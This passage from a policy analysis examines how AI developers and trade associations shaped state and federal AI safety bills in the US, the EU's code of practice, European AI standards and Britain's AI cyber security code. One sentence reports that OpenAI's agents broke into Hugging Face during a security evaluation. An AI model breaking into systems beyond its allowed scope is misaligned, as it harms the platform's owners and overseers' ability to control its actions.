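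CCIA has also fought state bills. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. When the White House called for a light national standard, also in March, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach, not adjusted to risk, might invite legal challenges.

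The argument has become harder to win. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. If federal law required an audit every year, the original version would prevent Massachusetts from adding three evaluations a year. The revised version would allow it to add them, but no state could reduce the requirement to one audit every two years.

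CCIA thinks such a floor solves only part of the problem, since companies would still face different rules in stricter states. A safety advocate could reply that developers can avoid this by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. That is easy if the states require a published safety plan, but difficult if two states require different tests of the same model.

In Congress, OpenAI was closer to CCIA on whether rules should be uniform than on what they should require. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company asked for mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations required before a model's release. BSA, one of OpenAI's associations, wanted frontier rules limited to material national security risks. OpenAI may thus have asked Congress for more than BSA did,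 in the same months that it asked Massachusetts for less than Anthropic did. But tests before release could target much the same risks that concerned BSA, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

### Why would a developer ask for stricter rules?

A developer may support a strict rule because it thinks the rule will prevent harm. It may also want credit for supporting the rule, expect the rule to cost competitors more, or hope to prevent a stricter one. A public letter of support is consistent with all four motives, so we have to look at what the rule would cost the developer and what the developer asks for in private.

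A developer sincerely concerned about safety should accept rules that burden it and ask for roughly the same rules in private as in public. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is some evidence of such concern, because evaluators would publish criticism of its models too. So is its consistent opposition to weakening liability. The leaked draft, a rare look at what Anthropic asked for privately, is mixed evidence, because the power to block models was far narrower than Amodei's June essay implied.

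Amodei explains the concessions as pragmatism, which would account well for any that legislators had demanded. But the FRONTIER Act, which has a Republican sponsor, already included standards for evaluators. By September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic may have known of other members who would not accept such terms, and Cimino said that some had deep reservations about any law that did not limit regulation. Anthropic's correspondence with congressional offices would show which concessions the offices had asked for and which the company had volunteered.

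Anthropic also had a reason to fear the power to block models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare, a legal publication, described in October. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. This may be true, but a company that has experienced what it considers an abuse of power may also sincerely believe that courts should check that power.

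OpenAI lobbied openly in Illinois and Massachusetts. Toenshoff's theory suggests that it would have left unpopular lobbying to its associations if reputation were its main concern, though perhaps few customers had heard of the bills. Within days of the leak of its draft AI safety bill, Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evidently the company cares what safety advocates think of it.

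Conviction and concern for reputation are especially hard to tell apart at Anthropic. In the November essay, Amodei writes that many people join the company because of its safety practices, and that competitors adopt such practices once they start losing candidates over them. A reputation for safety therefore helps the company recruit as well as pursue its stated mission. The two motives are easiest to distinguish in work that almost nobody reports on, such as the wording of a minor clause or a comment in a closed committee, because a company that mainly wants credit has little reason to ask for strict rules there.

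A rule can also burden some developers more than others. If an evaluation costs $5 million and a developer needs three a year, the total is 3 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.03 percent for one with $50 billion. A large developer could therefore gain from a rule it dislikes. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them might cost it less than it would cost competitors that have not started.

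Still, this does not explain everything Anthropic has asked for. Waiting periods before AI systems can be used to build their successors would slow Anthropic as well as its competitors, though they could also protect a leading company's position if trailing companies had to wait just as long. There would be strong evidence against the motive of raising rivals' costs if Anthropic supported a rule that bound it but exempted its competitors, or a duty that was clearly more expensive for it than for anyone else.

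The wish to avoid stricter law fits OpenAI's record well. It recommended the Illinois audits while Massachusetts was considering more demanding evaluations, then suggested leaving evaluations to the federal government. The Carnegie Endowment has found that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears the spread of state requirements more than any single federal rule. But a sincere change of mind could also explain what OpenAI did. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, and this gave the company a good reason to take outside testing more seriously.

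Researchers can use Trahan's revised bill to tell these explanations apart. A developer that wants every company to meet a national minimum should be willing to support a federal floor, even if some states go further. One that mainly wants to escape stricter state laws would gain much less from a floor and should oppose the change or lose interest in the bill. Amodei has said that federal law should mainly be a floor. If OpenAI and its associations also take positions on the revised text, researchers can compare what each wants from the same clause.

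## Who changed the safety chapter of the EU code of practice?

AI developers had more visible influence over the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice than their trade associations did. The experts who wrote the chapter said they made several changes in response to developers' objections, and they met developers in workshops that associations could not attend. The associations objected to some of the same provisions, but in more general terms.

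The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk", must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they meet these duties, while other companies must find another way to show this.

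### How the experts drafted it

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. Matthias Samwald, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups that wrote the safety chapter. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

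The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and took written comments on each. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. By the second draft, the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees the code, had received 427 submissions to an initial consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

The chairs also held workshops only for model providers. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) calls this understandable, since the companies would have to carry out the measures, but points out that civil society did not get the same treatment. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that took part in the drafting.

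In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of this access. It relies on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and the association BusinessEurope. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups and representatives of European business, could not attend.

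Those organisations took part in working group meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the chairs should answer, but they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

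The investigators also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another member of the consortium, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members. According to the investigators' sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This gave them a chance to slant the comments, but the investigators present no evidence that they did. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Wavestone would not say what work it had done, citing its clients' privacy.

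Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had used the same channels. The second claim is hard to believe, because the Commission itself had announced the provider workshops. Google had complained in January that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That may well have been true in the large meetings, but developers also had their own meetings.

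Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and outsiders can't check what its anonymous sources said. Its investigation ends with the third draft and concentrates on requests that succeeded. The third draft also made it harder for developers to avoid independent assessment, a change they did not want. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed that change but thought the experts had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft.

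Access may have become more unequal after the investigation. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati both wanted a stricter code. The US government also pressed the Commission that spring, when its mission to the EU sent a letter against the code, so a change that pleased American developers could also have been a concession to the US government.

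### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the first two drafts with the final text. The first draft was deliberately short on detail, so some later additions filled gaps.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Five | Four |
| Outside assessment before release | Sufficient independent testing | Only if the model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | Required, with two exemptions |
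| Incident reports | Without undue delay, including near misses | Without undue delay, with near misses optional | Within 2 to 15 days, with near misses only if linked to a serious incident |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Before release | By the day of release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Published documents | Safety framework and reports, with redactions | The same, or similar documents such as model cards | Summaries, and only where systemic risk makes them necessary |
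| Review of the safety framework | Every year | Every six months | Every year, or sooner if problems arise |

The result in the last row depends on the baseline, because the experts halved the frequency of reviews relative to the second draft but did not reduce it relative to the first.

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) includes notes in which the chairs explain many of their changes. These notes are better evidence than anything the California legislature published about SB 53, because they often identify who objected. But they refer to "providers" as a group, so they don't show which developer asked for what, or whether an association made the same request.

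The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has no comparable trail in its opening statement, which describes the chairs' work mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. One simplification removed the code's performance indicators, as LexisNexis (2025) reported. In the second draft, for example, the experts had proposed that developers repeat every six months all tests relevant to the highest level of risk. Without such targets, developers are freer to use better methods, but the AI Office finds it harder to show that a developer has done too little.

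### Which risks count

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft made automated AI research part of loss of human oversight, which left five. It also added a list of further risks, such as privacy violations and major accidents, that developers had to consider but did not necessarily have to treat as systemic.

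Corporate Europe Observatory describes this second list as a weaker category that gave lobbyists an opening, and it did give them somewhere to move a risk they disliked. But the first draft said only that developers "may" identify further risks, so the second draft was slightly stricter on this point.

The bigger change came in March 2025, when the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the weaker category. Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical wording in confidential papers to EU governments. Under the third draft, developers had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

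The investigators conclude from the identical wording that the two companies coordinated. The companies must at least have had a common source, but it could have been an association or a law firm. If it was an association, the two papers presented a collective position under individual companies' names, the reverse of what Toenshoff found among carmakers. The papers were confidential, and a company has less need to hide an unpopular request behind an association when it can make the request privately in its own name.

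There was also a legal argument for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate against job applicants. But if thousands of employers use the same biased model, it could spread the same error across a whole labour market. Which argument is better depends on whether "specific" refers only to the kind of harm or also to its scale. The experts may have accepted the legal argument on its merits, although the timing suggests that the lobbying at least drew their attention to it.

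*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposed moving harmful manipulation to the weaker category too. It argued that manipulation is hard to measure in a model itself because it depends on the product built around the model. The experts kept manipulation on the final list, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

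### Outside evaluators

Under the final code, developers may release a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write the acceptance criteria themselves, so outside evaluation is one of the main checks on their judgement.

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release but did not define "sufficient". Some respondents wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few experienced assessors, that the work might be unnecessary, and that the rule could turn into a system of official approval before release.

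In the second draft, the experts limited the requirement to two cases. A developer needed an outside assessor if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

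The dispute continued after the third draft. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies were still complaining of "burdensome" external risk assessments. The think tank interface (2025) argued that mandatory assessments before release were vital to protect citizens and make safety processes trustworthy. The unsigned industry paper called for the experts to make all external assessment optional, because the AI Act allows developers to choose between internal and external testing.

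The experts did not agree to that. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text requires independent evaluation unless the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption addresses the complaint that evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers that would rather test alone a reason not to search hard.

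The rules for evaluation after release became more precise. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), whereas the second draft had suggested 60 days. The chairs had noted earlier that few respondents objected to evaluation after release, which may explain why the requirement survived. Such evaluation cannot delay a launch or stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

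### Incidents and published documents

The experts initially wanted developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. In the second draft, they encouraged reports of near misses but did not require them. The chairs wrote that respondents liked the reporting rules but wanted more clarity, and that the first draft had been inconsistent about near misses. The change looks more like an editorial correction than a concession to lobbying.

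The unsigned paper later argued for removing the third draft's duty to track and report near misses, on the grounds that the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final text requires a developer to report data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident, so regulators may not hear of a recurring fault until it has caused harm.

In other respects the reporting rules became stricter. A developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must keep its records for five years, up from one year in the second draft.

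The first report on an incident needs only basic facts, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to California's 72-hour deadline. The developer can analyze the cause in later reports, and its final report is due 60 days after it resolves the incident. Anthropic signed the code with these deadlines in it.

Developers had more success in limiting what they must publish or submit in advance. The first draft required them to send the AI Office a safety report before releasing a model. Providers worried this implied that they needed approval, so the experts moved the deadline to the day of release. The chairs acknowledged this reason in the second draft, which makes it one of the clearest cases of developers changing the text. The later deadline weakens the requirement because officials can no longer count on reading the report before the model is released.

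Providers also said that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the experts let developers publish model cards, the shorter descriptions that many already release. The chairs also said they now allowed developers to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this. The final text required developers to publish only summaries, and only if these were necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office still receives the full reports, so the changes reduced the public's access more than the regulator's.

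After several kinds of stakeholder asked for more detail on whistleblower protection, the experts set out the main duties under the EU's whistleblower directive in the second draft. The final text, however, mentions informing staff of their rights and not retaliating against them only as examples of a "healthy risk culture". Employees still have legal protection under the directive, but the code adds little to it.

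### What the associations asked for

In May 2025 ten associations issued a joint statement on the code, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. They included BSA, ITI and CCIA's European branch, as well as a group for startups and business federations from Denmark, Sweden and Poland. The ten associations described their members as companies of all sizes, from model developers to businesses that use AI.

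The associations asked for a simpler and less prescriptive code. They objected to mandatory third-party involvement in risk assessments, to complex notification and reporting requirements, and to some of the copyright rules. They also warned that companies might not sign the code without changes. Unlike the unsigned industry paper, their statement contained no proposed amendments.

On outside assessment, the associations wanted roughly what providers had already asked for, so there is no sign that they weakened the developers' position. On the list of risks, Google and Microsoft went further than the associations, because they asked for a specific risk to be demoted and the joint statement did not mention any. The associations may have left discrimination out because they disagreed about it. Albareda Sanz and Fraussen found that EU groups often omit disputed points. But the associations also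 had no need to bring it up, because the experts had already moved discrimination by May.

The joint statement could still have helped developers by showing officials that complaints about the code came from more than a few American companies. It doesn't show how many of the smaller members had an opinion on third-party risk assessment, which only a handful of developers would have to arrange.

Developers, unlike associations, could also threaten to withhold their signatures. A civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the big developers, so the drafters wanted to give them enough to make them sign. Nemitz and Oueslati made the same point and argued that the Commission should not measure the code's success by who signed it.

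According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign the code without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati instead describe the announcement as a plain refusal, made in February 2025, months before the text was final. Only a conditional refusal would have given the drafters a reason to make concessions.

### Who accepted the final text

Two months after signing the same statement, CCIA Europe, BSA and ITI disagreed about the code the experts had published. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) called the burden on developers disproportionate and singled out external evaluations as too prescriptive. BSA and ITI praised the code as flexible and practical, according to Wharton's *EU AI Act Update*.

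Most large developers signed the code. The list of signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan, who said that the code's overreach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe. When Google's Kent Walker announced that his company would sign, he also warned that the code might slow AI development in Europe.

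BSA and ITI responded more mildly, which fits the fact that BSA's members Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did ITI's member Google. CCIA's position was closer to Meta's than to that of the developers that signed. This is some evidence for the critics' view that associations side with their most reluctant members, but CCIA did not tell anyone to refuse to sign, and its complaints also resemble Google's.

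Signing the code is also weak evidence that a developer likes the rules. The AI Act applies to a developer whether or not it signs, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. CCIA, however, argued that signatories would be worse off than companies that stayed out. Most developers evidently disagreed, or feared that refusing would damage their reputation and their relations with the regulator.

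xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the hardest part for every company to accept. One of the investigators' sources said that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing" compared with its resistance on copyright. CCIA likewise thought that the safety measures had become clearer while the copyright section had got worse.

Developers had less reason to fight the safety chapter if it required little that was new to them. Caroli and Uuk report that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Meta, acknowledged in February 2025 that the code largely matched the industry's best practices. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point as a criticism, because a code based on existing practices and voluntary promises may not make the leading developers much safer. Such a code could still bind developers that do less.

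### Delay and enforcement

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code appeared, 46 chief executives of European companies asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Wharton, the companies included Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral. On 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors had called the code incomplete.

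The chief executives asked for the pause under their companies' names, not through an established association. They included the heads of Airbus and BNP Paribas, which mainly use AI, so the request did not come only from developers that would have to follow the safety chapter. Mistral asked for the pause and then signed the code, which is consistent because a company can want a law postponed and still choose the easiest way to comply with it. Caroli and Uuk replied that companies had known the August 2025 start date for about a year. Commission leaders rejected the pause.

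In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. This was part of what the chief executives had sought. The Commission did not propose delaying the duties of general-purpose model providers, on which the code is based, although CCIA had asked in July for more time for those rules. Neither request is enough to establish who persuaded the Commission, since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had already criticised the Act as a burden on innovation, and the US government was pressing for looser rules.

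The duties of model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the start of enforcement at 2026 for new models and 2027 for those already on the market. Under the AI Act, fines for these providers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

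The AI Office can't fine Meta for refusing to sign, but it can require the company to show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements. The developers that signed have a further advantage over associations because they have formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Terms such as "similarly safe" and "adequate" access leave a lot to interpretation, so developers may gain or lose as much when the code is applied as they did when it was drafted.

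## Who shapes the technical standards that rules refer to?

Employees of technology companies help write the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act, and outsiders can rarely find out what any of them argued for. Companies need trade associations less here because they can send their own experts to the drafting committee, whose rules keep those experts' names out of the public record.

The standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, workplaces and critical infrastructure. The AI Act requires providers to reduce these systems' risks to an "acceptable" level but does not define the term. The code of practice covers general-purpose models, so these standards matter to frontier developers mainly when they provide high-risk systems themselves.

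### From a request to a legal presumption

The process begins when the European Commission asks a standards organisation to write a standard. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that bring together Europe's national standards organisations, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025, after the EU had adopted the Act.

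A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the standards in five working groups. The European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The observers explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write the text or vote.

Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. The committee works through the comments, and the national organisations vote on the result.

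After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, it gains legal force under the Act only if the Commission finds that it reflects the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must show that the method satisfies the Act. The European Parliament and national governments can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference.

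Only one standard, EN 18286, is known to have completed all these steps. It sets out the quality management system, or internal procedures, that a provider of high-risk AI needs. National bodies approved it in June 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Other standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The decision also favours organisations that can afford to keep someone on the committee.

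In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one of the reasons. A company that dislikes the duties can therefore gain from slow drafting even if the final standard is strict. Some people involved in the standards work suspect large companies of deliberate delay, but their suspicion is not evidence of it.

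### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants, so the only detailed count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and adding people whom other members' posts or conference profiles described as taking part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
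| Companies | 54 | 38 percent |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 percent |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16 percent |
| Civil society | 13 | 9 percent |
| Others | 29 | 20 percent |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent of the 143 people counted. The campaigners see no reason to suspect bias in what people report about themselves, but consultants and company staff may have more to gain than officials from advertising their committee work. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 in the count, the share from companies and consultancies could be between 39 and 68 percent. A corporate majority is therefore likely but not certain from the count alone. However, the Commission acknowledged that industry supplies most of the participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

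More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one person on the committee. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The investigation does not mention anyone from Anthropic or OpenAI. Individual companies far outnumbered trade associations, though at least two experts worked for one, the Brussels-based DigitalEurope.

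Consultants make it harder to tell who is represented on the committee. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several people on it, and consultants don't have to disclose publicly which clients they represent. Some may work for companies that already have employees on the committee.

Four organisations receive EU funding to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can argue in the working groups but have no vote. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that ANEC had access to the drafting, but not which clauses it changed.

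### Company employee or national expert?

Experts normally join through their country's standards organisation. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, an academic who leads one of the working groups, advises would-be participants to ask that organisation to nominate them. Each organisation also has a "mirror committee", where its members agree on the country's position before a vote.

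According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. This makes it harder to tell a company's position from a collective one. When the head of the Irish delegation speaks, the position may be Microsoft's, a compromise among Irish organisations, or both. Delegation heads have to present what their mirror committee agreed, so they can't substitute their employer's view. But they can influence the agreement beforehand, and the way they present it may affect how others respond.

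A company with branches in several countries can join each country's standards organisation. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands at the same time to express similar opinions, who all turned out to have the same line manager. The apparent agreement among seven countries could have been one company's view. A trade association might also exaggerate its support, but it would at least present its position as that of one organisation.

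National committees do little to offset industry's influence. More than half of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from industry, and only two came from civil society. An official on another national committee, who also spoke anonymously, said about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. A company that supplies one of those five could have more influence than the membership figures suggest.

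Toenshoff found that companies use associations to avoid public responsibility for unpopular positions. Confidentiality in JTC 21 can have the same effect. The code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation, and in August 2025 the Commission said it held no documents giving the experts' affiliations. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Outsiders can't tell whether companies ask for weaker standards than associations do until they can see who proposed a clause.

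### The fight over an imported standard

Disputes inside JTC 21 rarely become public, but one over EN 18286 did. The international bodies ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and an expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for the EU to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject.

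Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The Commission added that the international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. For example, if a recruitment tool wrongly rejected some disabled applicants, and fixing it would cost more than the company expected to lose in complaints, the company could accept the risk under the standard's definition. It would have to consider the harm to the applicants under the Act's definition, whatever the effect on its profits.

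The experts went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. The argument delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The companies did not get ISO/IEC 42001 adopted as it stood, and the Commission presumably found that EN 18286 had fixed the problems, since it published the reference. But this account relies heavily on one anonymous source and doesn't identify who defended each clause.

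Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told the investigators that standards tend to prescribe a process instead of an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company might carry out every required check for bias and still sell a biased system.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a collective body with a much narrower membership. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. Longterm Wiki lists it as a 501(c)(6) non-profit, the American tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which can lobby.

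The Frontier Model Forum's three listed mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance research, and to help companies, governments, universities and civil society share information. Lobbying is not among them, but the Forum does address policymakers. Its *Publications* lists five comments to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. An organization can use such comments to suggest a better test design or to request fewer tests, so calling them technical doesn't show whether they are lobbying.

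Its technical reports cover how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and manage advanced cyber risks. A May 2026 brief covers incident reporting. These are the subjects of the disputes in California, Massachusetts and Brussels, and its members have disagreed publicly about several of them. A joint report on outside assessment can describe good practice without settling whether the law should require it.

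In March 2025 the members also signed an agreement to share unpublished information about model weaknesses, threats, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If one company finds a jailbreak that works on several models, the others can block it before an attacker uses it. The *Progress Update* also says the exchange has become important for the Forum's work on best practices.

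This exchange is a clear example of Olson's selective incentives, since only members benefit fully. It also serves commercial interests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect competitors that violate their terms of service by extracting results from their models.

It is harder to establish whether the Forum's documents have shaped any rule. The Forum published briefs on safety frameworks and thresholds between November 2024 and February 2025, while experts were drafting the EU code. Both the code and California's SB 53 require developers to have such frameworks. But Anthropic had already written a safety policy, so the drafters could have taken the idea from a single company. The Forum acknowledged that the code largely matched industry practice, but similarity between the texts does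 not show that one came from the other.

The Forum's September 2025 comment on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI offers a better way to check for influence. If NIST's next draft included wording that only the Forum had proposed, that would be good evidence of influence. Researchers could then check whether the wording made the testing more demanding, and whether any member had separately asked for something stricter.

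### Britain's AI cyber security code

The record is clearer in Britain, because the government consulted the public before it took a text to a standards body. From May to August 2024, it sought views on a voluntary code for protecting AI systems from attack, which it wanted to turn into a global standard. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68 percent of them from organisations. Many came from trade or membership bodies.

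Of the 116 respondents who answered the question, 80 percent supported the plan and 11 percent opposed it. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that some of its members agreed with the government, but most who contributed saw no need for a new national code. If techUK answered no, all those members together counted as one of about 13 objectors. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the industry supported the code.

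techUK disclosed that some of its members were happy with the code but most of those who took part were not, which is an unusual disclosure for an association. Its response followed the majority, so it was weaker than what some members would have accepted, but it was not weakened to satisfy a minority. techUK wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards first and then look for gaps.

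The government went ahead anyway. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so changing one word can strengthen or weaken a provision. The table compares parts of the May 2024 draft with the January 2025 code.

| Subject | Change | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Four provisions became two shorter ones | Some respondents found them too prescriptive, with no agreed international method |
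| Staff training | Fixed time periods removed | To make the code less prescriptive |
| Restoring a system to a known good state | "Shall" became "should" | Feedback |
| Digital fingerprints to verify components | "Should" became "shall" | Feedback |
| Accessible guidance for users | "Should" became "shall" | Feedback |
| Repeating evaluations on released models | New provision | Feedback |
| Transferring or retiring models and data | New principle | Feedback and international alignment |

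The testing provisions became less detailed, but they still called for independent security testers, which developers and trade associations resisted in the EU. The government also declined requests to make the code mandatory, citing support for its own plan. The code therefore kept its most important limit, which was that no company had to follow even the "shall" provisions.

As with California's SB 53, the explanations don't show who asked for each change. The government attributes changes to "feedback" or "some stakeholders", so a reader can't tell whether an association, a company or an individual engineer asked to cut the testing provisions.

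The British government then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), partly because industry has a key role there, the process is usually fast and the standards are free. By contrast, the EU had left ETSI out of its request for AI Act standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

ETSI published a technical specification in 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. National standards organisations reviewed and approved the standard but not the specification, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes new standard setting baseline cybersecurity requirements*. The standard, like the British code, has 13 principles. ETSI did not write it under the Commission's request for AI Act standards, so following it does not by itself create a presumption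 of compliance with the Act.

techUK's response to the new standard was favourable. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes it as a common framework that helps organisations deal with cyber risks, and notes that it builds on the British code. The association had not necessarily changed its mind, because it had asked for closer alignment with other countries, and a European standard provides more of that than a national code.

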